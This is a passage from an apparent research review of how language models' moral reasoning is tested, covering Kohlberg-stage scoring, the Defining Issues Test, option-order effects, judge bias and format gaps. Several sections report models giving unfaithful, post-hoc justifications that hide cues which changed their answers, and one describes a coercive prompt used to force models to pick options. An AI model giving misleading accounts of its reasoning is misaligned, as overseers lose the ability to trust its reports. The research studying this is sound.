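Irrelevant text also affected the answers. The researchers added empty sentences such as "It is what it is" to the fables, and matching distractors such as "Accept things as they are." They also swapped characters and inserted traits from other stories. Together, these changes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 84 to 72 percent. Swapping characters alone lowered it by less than two points, so the model was not simply matching famous characters to morals it had memorized.

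The models tested on this benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do better. The benchmark also tests understanding of what a fable teaches, which is different from judging what someone ought to do. A person can understand that a fable recommends caution and still disagree. But the results show how much the score on a multiple-choice test can depend on which wrong options are offered and on whether the respondent may reject every option.

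### Option order

GPT-3's preference for certain positions is an extreme case of a wider problem. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that how the options are presented and how the prompt is formatted can confound the results of moral-choice tests. The usual remedy is to present the items in many orders and average the scores. Tanmay and colleagues combined eight orders of the 12 considerations with all six orders of the three possible verdicts, for a total of 48 prompts. Eight is a tiny fraction of the possible orders, but it is enough to keep a fixed preference for certain positions from being mistaken for moral insight. They also set the models to always output their most probable answer, so most of the considerable variation between runs must have come from rearranging the prompt.

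Han and Chua used the same prompts in all ten runs, so their small standard deviations show that the chatbots respond consistently to the same prompts, but not that their rankings would stay the same if the order changed. Some of the five-point difference between Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 could come from differences in how position affects their responses.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the moral choices of GPT-5.2 and four other models each fitted a ranking. The models had to choose the worse of two moral violations, such as an act of physical harm and an act of disloyalty. The researchers built six sets of these choices and presented every pair in both orders. If a model's choices fit a ranking, and it judges harm worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disrespect for authority, it should also judge harm worse than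 disrespect.

Reversing the order of the pairs changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but as the second least bad when the order was reversed. Averaging over all sets and both orders still produced clear and nearly identical rankings for four of the five models, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek's model, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

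Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and read each choice from the probabilities of the first word, so models that reason before answering may be more stable. Even so, their finding suggests that while shuffling prevents a model from gaining points by favoring a position, a P-score averaged over 48 prompts may describe priorities that the model never shows on any one prompt. Researchers can check for this by reporting how often the same items reach the top four when the order changes.

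### Test items in the training data

A model may have seen a dilemma, its items or a discussion of the answers during training. The DIT's publisher charges for the test, which offers some protection, but the Heinz story is in many textbooks. Researchers also reprint dilemmas. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), for example, has a public appendix listing 16 scenarios developed from the DIT, the Moral Judgment Interview and the Moral Competence Test.

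Testing models on new dilemmas is the most direct control for familiarity. If familiarity had inflated their scores, the models should have done better on the five published dilemmas than on the four new ones. In the English scores in the table above, GPT-4 averaged 56 on both sets. ChatGPT averaged 40 on the published dilemmas and 59 on the new ones, and Llama2-Chat averaged 38 and 62, respectively. This is evidence against a large advantage from memorization, unless the new dilemmas were much easier.

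The results in translation weakly suggest such an advantage for GPT-4. Its average on the published dilemmas was 6 to 20 points lower in every other language than in English, while its average on the new dilemmas never changed by more than 5 points. One would expect this pattern if English discussions of the published dilemmas had helped it. But the DIT's older American stories may be harder to translate, and the other two models did not show the same pattern. Both models' scores fell more on the new dilemmas than on the published ones when the language changed from English to Chinese.

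Tanmay and colleagues published their new dilemmas in full in 2023, so later models may have trained on them. A researcher who wants to use this control today has to write new dilemmas and keep them private until testing is finished.

### Refusals

The DIT's sixth dilemma is whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller. Tanmay and colleagues left it out because most of the models did not answer it, probably due to content filters. PaLM-2 also gave no answer to the Prisoner dilemma, on which every other model did badly, so its average of 52.24 covers only eight dilemmas. Llama2-Chat averaged 52.85 on those eight and 48.9 on all nine.

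The remedy is to compare models only on dilemmas that all of them answered, as Tanmay and colleagues did here, and to report refusals separately. Refusals may have become less common, since Han and Chua got complete responses from all four of their chatbots on the DIT-2, which includes a similar dilemma about a doctor and a painkiller.

### Principled wording

Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people may prefer answers that sound principled. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of undergraduates in large part because of their style. A model trained on such preferences might rank an item about rights highly because it resembles text that people approved of. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses a more general worry, the "facsimile problem," in which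 a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments.

The DIT studies give mixed evidence for this explanation. GPT-3, which had not had this kind of training, scored at chance, and the later chatbots, which had, did much better. But the training also taught them to follow instructions, which GPT-3 could not do, so their higher scores may not come from a preference for lofty language. The Prisoner and Webster results count against a simple version of the explanation. A model that always chose the most principled-sounding items should do well on every dilemma, unless the postconventional items in those two are plainly worded.

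The DIT's meaningless items can't show whether a model prefers meaningful items because they sound lofty. Swapping the items' styles would be a stronger control. A researcher could rewrite a Stage 5 item in plain language, as "whether her life matters more than what the druggist owns," and a Stage 2 item in lofty language, as "whether reciprocal benefits would accrue to Heinz from his wife's continued existence." If the model's preference followed the style instead of the stage, its P-score would fall.

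### Norms from other dilemmas

The claim that GPT-4 reasons like a graduate student is based on comparing its average score on nine dilemmas with human scores on the DIT, which includes only five of them. The human scores also cover the painkiller dilemma, which was not given to the models. By the same norms, ChatGPT would rank as an average adult on the published dilemmas, where it scored 40, and as a graduate student on the new ones, where it scored 59. The new dilemmas' higher random baseline accounts for only 5 of the 19 points between those scores.

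The norms differ widely. Tanmay and colleagues give a range of 53 to 63 for graduate students, while *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* gives a typical range of 38.5 to 42.3 for people at graduate level. GPT-4's 55.68 is near the bottom of the first range and about 13 points above the top of the second. Scores also depend on the form of the test. Han's undergraduates averaged 53 on the behavioral DIT, which is the bottom of Tanmay and colleagues' range for graduate students.

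Subtracting the random baseline from a score removes the part of the difference that comes from the number of postconventional items. It can't correct for dilemmas that are harder for other reasons. Researchers would have to give people and models the same dilemmas in the same form to do that.

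## Language models on open-ended moral questions

A language model that receives only a dilemma, with no list of considerations to rank or eliminate, has to supply its own. Models do this fluently, but it is hard to tell what their answers are evidence of. Researchers learn more from the arguments a model gives than from its description of its own reasoning, which can be inaccurate. Asking for a description is quicker, and *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) had models estimate what percentage of their difficult moral decisions fell at each of Kohlberg's stages. Arguments can take some effort to obtain. In the same study, several models at first declined to endorse any action, and the researchers had to press them for a choice.

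### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected open answers from 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and several much smaller models, and had other language models assign each answer a stage. The models responded to the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, and dilemmas about an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise.

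Kasat and colleagues presented each dilemma with three prompts: a simple request for a response, an instruction to reason step by step, and an instruction to respond as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers for every combination, which would make 702 if none were missing, and they report more than 600.

| Stage | Models' answers | Human baseline used in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
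| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Eighty-six percent of the models' answers were at stage 5 or 6, compared with 20 percent in the human baseline. The models' average stages ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Larger models tended to score higher, but a model's size group accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in scores. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17.

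The average stage was 5.20 with the plain prompt, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 with the philosopher's role. Kasat and colleagues found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.15) and concluded that postconventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out." That conclusion is too strong, because a test on 13 models could easily miss a real effect and the 0.41 difference between the plain prompt and the philosopher's role is two-fifths of the range between models. All three prompts also invited a thoughtful answer. Hains found that young people scored higher when they answered as police officers, and a comparable experiment with models would include roles that might lower their scores.

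### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues call their explanation "moral ventriloquism." They mean that alignment training, such as training on human preferences, teaches a model the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it in people. There was a similar worry about principled wording in the DIT, but here the models compose the wording themselves.

They argue that if a model has genuine moral reasoning, its stage of moral reasoning should rise substantially with size, respond to prompting and vary between dilemmas, and its answers should resemble those of human adults. They found little of this. They distinguish their finding that models use postconventional language from the hypothesis that no genuine reasoning lies behind it, which they say would need evidence from inside the models.

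The expected patterns are questionable, though. Children pass through the stages as they grow up, but a model learns from text that adults have already written, including a great deal of moral philosophy, so it could acquire postconventional arguments without going through Stage 2. The study also compared different finished models rather than following one model through training. A professional philosopher would probably give postconventional answers to all six dilemmas, under all three prompts, without merely imitating moral reasoning. Either good imitation or good understanding would be expected to produce high and steady scores.

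The evidence that alignment training is responsible is also weak. The study had no group of models without such training, and the type of training had no significant overall effect on stage (p = 0.065). Kasat and colleagues offer Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial control because it received less training on moral questions. They say it had a sparser moral vocabulary and a lower average stage, but its average of 5.33 was higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size from the same family. If a model can use fewer moral terms and still score as high, vocabulary alone does not explain the scores.

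### The judges and the human baseline

Kasat and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 as judges but did not check their scores against those of human coders. The judges' average scores were 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35, respectively. These similar averages show that no judge was much more generous than the others, but the judges could still have assigned different stages to the same answer. For example, if two judges each put a random 40 percent of answers at Stage 6 and the rest at Stage 5, their averages would be identical, but they would agree on only 52 percent of the answers. Kasat and colleagues describe agreement as high but give no figure for individual answers.

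The judges may also share a bias, since all three have had alignment training. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend human validation. They argue that generally inflated scores could not explain why models scored so consistently across dilemmas. But a judge that gave at least Stage 5 to any answer mentioning rights would produce that consistency.

Scores above 5 are also a problem because Kohlberg's final manual has no Stage 6. The models' average scores range from 5 to 6, so they mostly reflect how often the judges chose Stage 6 over Stage 5. The ranking of the models therefore depends on a distinction that Kohlberg could not make reliably.

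The human baseline is weakly supported. Kasat and colleagues say they drew partly on the Moral Machine experiment, a 2018 study that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. That experiment recorded people's choices but not their justifications, and it did not assign moral stages. The other source they mention is the general literature on moral development. Kohlbergian interviews find far less postconventional reasoning in people than the judges found in models, so the direction of the difference is believable, but its exact size is not.

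To measure the difference, the study uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and, in bits, 1 when they do not overlap at all. The formula first averages the two distributions, then measures how far each is from that average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Here P and Q are the percentages for models and people, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The percentages in the table above give a divergence of about 0.36 bits. Some researchers report the square root, which is a distance and would be about 0.60 here. The study reports a mean of 0.71, which could still be correct because it is an average over separate models, and such an average can be higher than the divergence of their pooled answers. But the study also gives the range as 0.20 to 0.76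 in one place and says elsewhere that every model was above 0.60.

The stage percentages have a similar problem. A breakdown by model shows Stage 4 answers only from Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11 percent each, and almost no answers at lower stages. That would put about 98 percent of all answers at Stages 5 and 6, instead of 86 percent. The pooled percentages imply an average stage of 5.12, but the mean of the 13 models' averages is 5.38. Both versions support the claim that postconventional answers were very common, but it is unclear which scores the statistical tests used.

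### Consistency across dilemmas

Average scores varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues call this consistency "near-robotic" and cite as evidence an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model. They argue that a system producing identical outputs for different problems is not reasoning about them.

It is hard to tell what the correlation measures about any one model. An intraclass correlation compares the differences between subjects with the variation in each subject's own scores. The appendix treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, which would yield one number for the whole group, not one for each model. This contradicts a figure caption that describes DeepSeek V3.1's value as notably low. The group's number would show whether different dilemmas separate the models in the same way. If every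 model scored one stage lower on the stolen food than on Heinz, the version of the statistic in the appendix would still be a perfect 1, even though every model had responded differently to the two dilemmas.

A more basic objection is that answers at the same stage can still differ. A model might defend Heinz by appealing to a right to life, and defend telling a patient the truth by appealing to a right to make informed decisions. Both arguments could be at Stage 5, even though each is specific to its dilemma. The models' choices did change with the dilemma. They nearly always recommended breaking the rule in the trolley, food and promise dilemmas, and following it in the doctor's. Kohlberg also expected people to reason at much the same stage about different problems, so he would not have found a steady stage suspicious.

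### Moral decoupling

Kasat and colleagues use the term "moral decoupling" for cases where a model gives a Stage 5 or 6 justification for an action more typical of Stage 3 or 4. Justifications and actions were fairly closely associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). But some models showed a large gap between the two, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues regard this gap as a failure of logic and the clearest behavioral sign of ventriloquism.

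Kohlberg assigned stages to justifications, but the study sorts actions into rule-breaking and rule-following and treats rule-breaking as the principled option. A model might say that Heinz should not steal, because a community that has fairly agreed on property rights should change unjust prices through public decisions. This is a recognizable Stage 5 argument for obeying the law, but the study would count it as a mismatch. The problem is worse in the doctor's dilemma, where telling the patient the truth both follows a rule and respects the patient's autonomy.

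A model can contradict itself, for example by arguing that life outranks property in every case and then, without any further reason, advising Heinz to let his wife die. To find such contradictions, a scorer would have to read each argument and check whether the conclusion follows from it. For future work, Kasat and colleagues suggest a test closer to this, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding response conflicts with the correct action.

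### Answers scored by people

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to play a teacher and gave them 88 open-ended dilemmas, such as conflicts between a student's confidentiality and school rules. Nine experts in education and related fields assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's three levels by majority vote. Their agreement was good, at 0.80 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

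The scores run from 1 for preconventional to 3 for postconventional. In English, nine models averaged between 2.53 and 2.81, so most of their answers were postconventional. The other five averaged almost exactly 2, the conventional level. One of these, DeepSeek R1, averaged 1.97, although the judges in the study by Kasat and colleagues put all its answers at Stage 5 or 6. The teacher role may partly explain the lower scores, since a teacher has good reason to mention school rules. The scores still suggest that postconventional language is less automatic than the ventriloquism hypothesis implies.

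The scores in Chinese make this result harder to trust. The same five models averaged between 2.84 and 2.93 on the Chinese versions of the dilemmas. Jiang and colleagues attribute the change to cultural norms in the training data. But Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B both rose by almost a full level, while Qwen2.5-32B, from the same family and between them in size, scored about 2.7 in both languages. It is not obvious why cultural norms would affect the largest and smallest of the three models but not the middle one. The way the researchers collected or presented the answers may have contributed, and good agreement among coders would not reveal this.

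### Finding what matters in a story

Even an open-ended question gives the respondent some help. The Heinz story mentions the dying wife, the druggist's profit and the failed attempt to borrow money, and omits irrelevant details, so a respondent can assume that whatever is in the story matters. A carefully written dilemma resembles a recognition test in that a researcher has already picked out the relevant considerations.

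Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, a paper they revised in 2026, tested how much models depend on this help. They gave six models a story and asked them to do five things:

- identify up to five morally relevant features
- weight the features so that the weights add up to 100
- explain why each feature matters
- recommend an action
- say what further information would help

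People recruited online answered the same questions. Other people then read pairs of answers without being told which came from a model, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

The first experiment used 12 published stories, including the Heinz dilemma and the dilemmas about Monica and Rajesh that Tanmay and colleagues gave to models. The second used true-to-life narratives from an unpublished collection. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded wording and add irrelevant detail, and a moral philosopher picked the best 12.

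In one of these cluttered stories, a man named Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue. It is a warm day, dogs are barking and a train passes. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. The respondent must then say what further action Ethan should take. The story never uses the word "neglect," so the respondent has to notice that the children may need help.

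Kilov and colleagues estimated each model's strength from the pairwise choices with a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players. If β is the difference in strength between a model's answers and the human ones, the chance that a reader prefers the model's answer is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

The table gives these chances for identifying relevant features. A dash means that the model's answers did not differ significantly from the human ones.

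| Model | Published stories | Cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |

Four models were better than people at identifying relevant features in the published stories and none was worse, but in the cluttered stories three were worse and none was better. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude were also better than people at weighting the features in the published stories, while Claude and Gemini were worse at this in the cluttered ones. On the cluttered stories, no model differed significantly from people in explaining the features or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was still better at asking for further information. The models evidently had more trouble deciding which features mattered than writing about them.

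The differences are modest, however. For a cluttered story, a reader would still prefer Claude's answer to the human one about four times in ten. Readers also disagreed a good deal. On average, 73 percent sided with the majority on a given comparison, but eight readers choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64 percent.

For each story, the researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers, favoring those with extensive and persuasive justifications. This selection makes it more impressive that models matched or beat people on the published stories and less damning that some lost on the cluttered ones. It also makes the experiments harder to compare. Scores are relative to the selected human answers, so if those happened to be better in the second experiment, every model would appear to get worse.

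The experiments also differed in other ways. The cluttered stories were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data, and their wording was less suggestive. Most readers in the first experiment lived in North America, and most in the second lived in the United Kingdom. A cleaner test would give the same readers each story with and without the clutter. GPT-4o helped rewrite the stories, which might also have improved its own results. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the weakness may have shrunk since.

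The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and readers did not rate them significantly higher than the other human answers. Either the philosophers were no better at these tasks, or ordinary readers could not tell that they were. If readers could not tell, they might also miss differences in quality between models.

### Whether stated reasons produce the answer

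In *Beyond Verdicts*, three of the same researchers (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested models. All but one had models make moral judgments, but only 33 required justifications, and 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning. By their assessment, just one paper gave models a raw stream of information instead of a prepared case. None investigated whether a model's justification was the actual basis for its verdict.

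Snoswell and colleagues argue that this matters because a justification is useful only if it expresses considerations that would also count in similar cases. If a model approves of Heinz's theft on the grounds that life outranks property, one would like to infer its answer about another theft that saves a life. That inference fails if something other than that reason produced the approval.

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They cannot easily read that process from a model's internal calculations, so they usually look for mismatches in its behavior. They often ask a question twice, adding a cue the second time, such as a remark that the user favors option B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the cue.

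Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used this method with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. When a cue had changed its answer, R1 described the cue's influence 59 percent of the time. A DeepSeek model without this training did so only 7 percent of the time.

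Models may also omit some kinds of influence more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. In a moral version, a user might mention admiring Heinz. The remark could make the model more likely to approve of the theft, even though its answer discusses only the right to life.

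*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason again did better, but were not entirely faithful.

These experiments mostly used questions with correct answers, so their percentages may not apply to moral dilemmas. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Models either reasoned before choosing or explained their choice afterward.

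A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that comes after a choice cannot have caused it. Reasoning that comes before the choice can influence it, but doesn't have to. The order affected both what models wrote and what they chose. Samway and colleagues used an LLM to sort the models' reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and deontological ones, which appeal to duties, rights or fairness. The LLM's labels matched human annotations well (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

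| | Reasons before choice | Reasons after choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share minus deontological share | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Score for saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When models chose before giving reasons, they saved the larger group less often but gave more reasons based on outcomes. Samway and colleagues suggest that the choice came from associations learned in training, for example with people's age or status, and that the model then constructed a justification. Reasons given before the choice correlated more strongly than reasons given afterward with how often models saved the larger group. But these correlations are across models, so they show that models which often cite the number of lives tend to save more people, not that citing it caused a particular choice.

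The question "What should Heinz do, and why?" lets a model give its verdict before its reasons, and many models will. The score could then reflect an explanation written after the decision. Researchers can ask for the reasons first, but that instruction may change the decision. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought as well as a final answer, so researchers have to decide which to score and report that choice. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines divergence between the two.

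*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made models' moral verdicts only slightly more stable. If a model's verdict changes with the wording, a well-organized argument for that verdict is poor evidence of the verdict it would give next time.

A Stage 5 answer shows that a model can compose a Stage 5 argument, even if the argument had no influence on the verdict. A researcher needs further evidence to conclude that the model decides such cases on Stage 5 grounds. Haidt's work on intuition suggests that people's explanations have the same weakness, and a scorer can't use an interview manual to determine whether a reason came before or after the judgment. But models are easier to test, because a researcher can change one fact and ask again in a new conversation, where the model has no memory of the earlier one.

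If a model says Heinz should steal the drug because his wife will die without it, a researcher can test this explanation by making her illness painful but not fatal and seeing whether the verdict changes. They can also change something the model never mentioned, such as Heinz's nationality, and see whether the verdict stays the same. A model could pass both checks for reasons other than the one it gave, but if it fails either, its explanation was at best incomplete.

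## Comparing the two formats in the same model

No one appears to have published a study that scores one language model's stage of moral reasoning in both formats. Two studies came close. In 2023 Han gave ChatGPT a short recognition test and also asked it to explain a verdict, but did not assign the explanation a stage. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports P-scores for DeepSeek R1 and describes the reasoning the model wrote during the test, but does not assign that reasoning a stage either. Its descriptions also conflict. According to one passage, R1 put professional duty ahead of kindness and autonomy in both English and Chinese, but according to another, it put personal trust ahead of professional duty in English. Even a stage score for this reasoning would not have been a pure production score, because R1 could read the test's 12 considerations before writing.

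Testing whether models have a format gap therefore requires combining results from separate studies. Those results suggest a reversed gap, in which models score higher when they write their own answers than when they choose from a list.

### The separate results side by side

Kasat and colleagues found that 86 percent of models' written answers were at Stage 5 or 6, while GPT-4 had a P-score of only 55.68 when Tanmay and colleagues tested it. People show the opposite pattern. Those Stevens tested in Ottawa had an average P-score of 36, but their average interview score was well below Stage 4.

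However, the 30-point difference between the two model results does not measure the gap, because the two scores count different things. The 86 percent is the share of written answers whose main stage was postconventional. A P-score counts the top four choices, and the second, third and fourth together carry six of the ten points for each dilemma. If GPT-4 had ranked a postconventional item first 86 percent of the time and put postconventional items in 36 percent of the other places, its P-score would have been 10 × (0.86 × 4 + 0.36 × 6) = 56, almost exactly its actual score. There would then be no gap, because its top choice would have been postconventional as often as the models' written answers were.

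The studies differ in almost everything else, and the Heinz dilemma is the only dilemma they share. GPT-4 was one of the three judges of the written answers but not one of the 13 models that wrote them. The rankings date from 2023, while the study of written answers came out in 2026.

GPT-4o allows a closer comparison, because different researchers have given it both kinds of test. On the DIT-2, Han and Chua found that it gave 59.4 percent of its ranking weight to Stage 5 and 6 items, 21.8 percent to Stage 4 items and 18.8 percent to Stage 2 and 3 items. Kohlberg's final manual goes no higher than Stage 5. If all postconventional items are therefore counted as Stage 5, the ranked items average between 4.2 and 4.4, depending on how many of the lowest ones came from Stage 2. Kasat and colleagues' judges put about 11 percent of GPT-4o's written answers at Stage 4 and the rest higher, which by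 the same rule averages about 4.9. The gap would then be reversed, with the written answers half a stage or a little more above the ranked items.

Even this gap could come from the lower-ranked choices. First choices carry 40 percent of the ranking weight, so GPT-4o could have ranked a postconventional item first in every dilemma and still received a P-score of 59.4. Its first choices would then average Stage 5, slightly above its written answers.

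For DeepSeek R1, the size of the gap depends on who scored the written answers. *Thoughtology* reports an English P-score of 35 for R1, barely above the random baseline of 25 to 33. Kasat and colleagues' judges put all of R1's written answers at Stage 5 or 6, which would imply a very large reversed gap. But Jiang and colleagues' human experts placed its English answers, written in the role of a teacher, at the conventional level on average. By their scores, there may be hardly any gap. In Chinese, the experts scored R1's answers higher, while its P-score was six points lower, at 29.

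### Changing the format but not the model

Other researchers have put similar questions to the same models in different formats. Their experiments show how much a model's answers can depend on the format, though they did not measure stages.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the Political Compass Test. For each of its 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people," respondents must choose one of four options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. When the researchers listed the options but did not require a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked one. A version of Mistral 7B picked one most often, but for only 76 percent of the statements. The researchers read a sample of 100 responses that made no valid choice. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion,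 and 63 included arguments for both sides.

They then tried increasingly forceful instructions. The last one warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model picked an option. The GPT-3.5 models usually complied when told to choose, but the GPT-4 models almost never did. A forced choice may therefore reveal a position that the model would not take when answering freely.

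The models' answers changed again when they could respond freely, but small differences in wording also affected answers within the multiple-choice format. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view." Across ten wordings, it switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements. A difference between formats therefore means little unless it is larger than the differences that rewording produces within one format.

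Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that models, including GPT-4o and large versions of Llama, were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Another model classified the open-ended answers by the position they took. The study used about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics ranging from euthanasia to Thanksgiving. Röttger and colleagues found less stability, which the choice of models may partly explain, since their rewording experiment used only GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model. Moore and colleagues also included uncontroversial topics, on which models were more consistent. They tested 165 people as well, but only with reworded or related questions, so they did not measure how changing the format affects people's answers.

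Both studies compared the positions models took, which Kohlberg would call content. A model could approve of Heinz's theft in both formats but write a Stage 5 justification and choose a Stage 3 one, so its verdicts could be stable even if its stage of reasoning differed greatly between formats.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked ten basic values, such as power and hedonism, by their importance to each of eight openly available models. They made two rankings from standard questionnaires, one from each, and a third from how likely the model was to generate certain ready-made responses. There were five responses to each of 104 real requests for help or advice, and a survey of 681 people had already established which values the responses expressed. On average, the two questionnaire rankings correlated at 0.74, but each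 correlated with the third at only about 0.3.

Song and colleagues attribute some of this difference to questionnaire items that make it obvious which value they measure. When they made the items less obvious, models' answers to items about the same value became less alike. A DIT item about basic rights may give away its purpose in the same way. If so, models may get higher recognition scores than their ordinary writing would justify, which would produce a gap in the same direction as people's. But in the second part of the study, the researchers only measured the probability of existing responses. The models wrote nothing themselves, so the study is only a partial substitute for a comparison with a production test.

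Writing can also change what a model chooses. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) gave 12 open models moral questions from four datasets. The models either picked an answer immediately or wrote out their reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning brought every family of models closer, on average, to the answers that the datasets treat as correct. Both versions ended in a choice, so the study did not compare recognition with production, but it shows that a recognition score can depend on whether the model writes before choosing.

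Reasoning models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can compose its own argument about Heinz and then look for the item closest to it, and if it does, its recognition score partly measures production. People may do something similar in their heads. Researchers can switch this reasoning off in some models, as Jiang and colleagues did with Qwen3-235B, and see whether the recognition score changes.

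### Why models might do better when they write

A list of arguments helps people who struggle to compose their own. Language models need that help less because they are trained to produce text. To rank the DIT's items, a model has to interpret 12 fragments, compare them and report the result in the required form. Mistakes at any of these steps move its score toward the random baseline, as does a tendency to favor certain positions when the items are shuffled.

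Changing a test's instructions can shift scores more than changing the model. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave models either the premises of a philosophical argument or its conclusion and asked for the missing part. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting for missing claims and for wrong extra ones. In the original version of the test, all 12 models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.510 when asked to list all the premises and 0.662 when told how many to list. Asking for only the single most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200.

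Kierans and colleagues also removed the passage each argument came from, which barely hurt the models' scores and often raised them. In one version of the task, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.544 to 0.679. They conclude that the models already knew these well-known arguments and that the passage sometimes distracted them. Narvaez and Bock treat the written items of the DIT as help for people, but extra text may help models less or even lower their scores. This evidence is indirect because the passages were not lists of options. The language model that graded the answers also agreed only moderately with a human grader.

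Some of the apparent advantage of writing may come from the scoring. In the study by Kasat and colleagues, models with ordinary preference training wrote an average of 241 words per answer, and reasoning models wrote 387. Longer answers have more room for a principle that judges would place at a high stage. Across models, higher stages also correlated with denser language (0.61) and more complex sentences (0.55). The models that wrote this way may have argued better, or the judges may have rewarded their style.

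There is also a reason to expect a human-like gap. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* cites Kilov and colleagues' experiments with cluttered stories to argue that standard test stories may spare models much of the moral reasoning. If models depend on a researcher to pick out what matters, a list of considerations should help them even more. The same model might then have a reversed gap on the tidy Heinz story and a human-like gap on a cluttered one.

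### A matched experiment

To measure the gap directly, researchers would have to change the format and keep everything else as similar as possible. They could start by writing 36 new dilemmas, each with a tidy version and a cluttered one, and keeping them private until testing is finished. To connect the results with earlier work, they could add some of the 16 scenarios in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, which come from the main human tests. They would need to analyze these separately, since models may have trained on them.

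For each dilemma, the researchers would write four reasons in favor of each verdict, one each from Stages 2 to 5. The reasons should be complete arguments of equal length and in the same plain tone. For Heinz, the Stage 2 and Stage 5 reasons might be:

- He should take the drug, because he depends on his wife for company and help, and a few months in prison would cost him less than losing her.
- He should take the drug, because a person's life matters more than another person's profit, and people choosing rules together would not let a price decide who lives.

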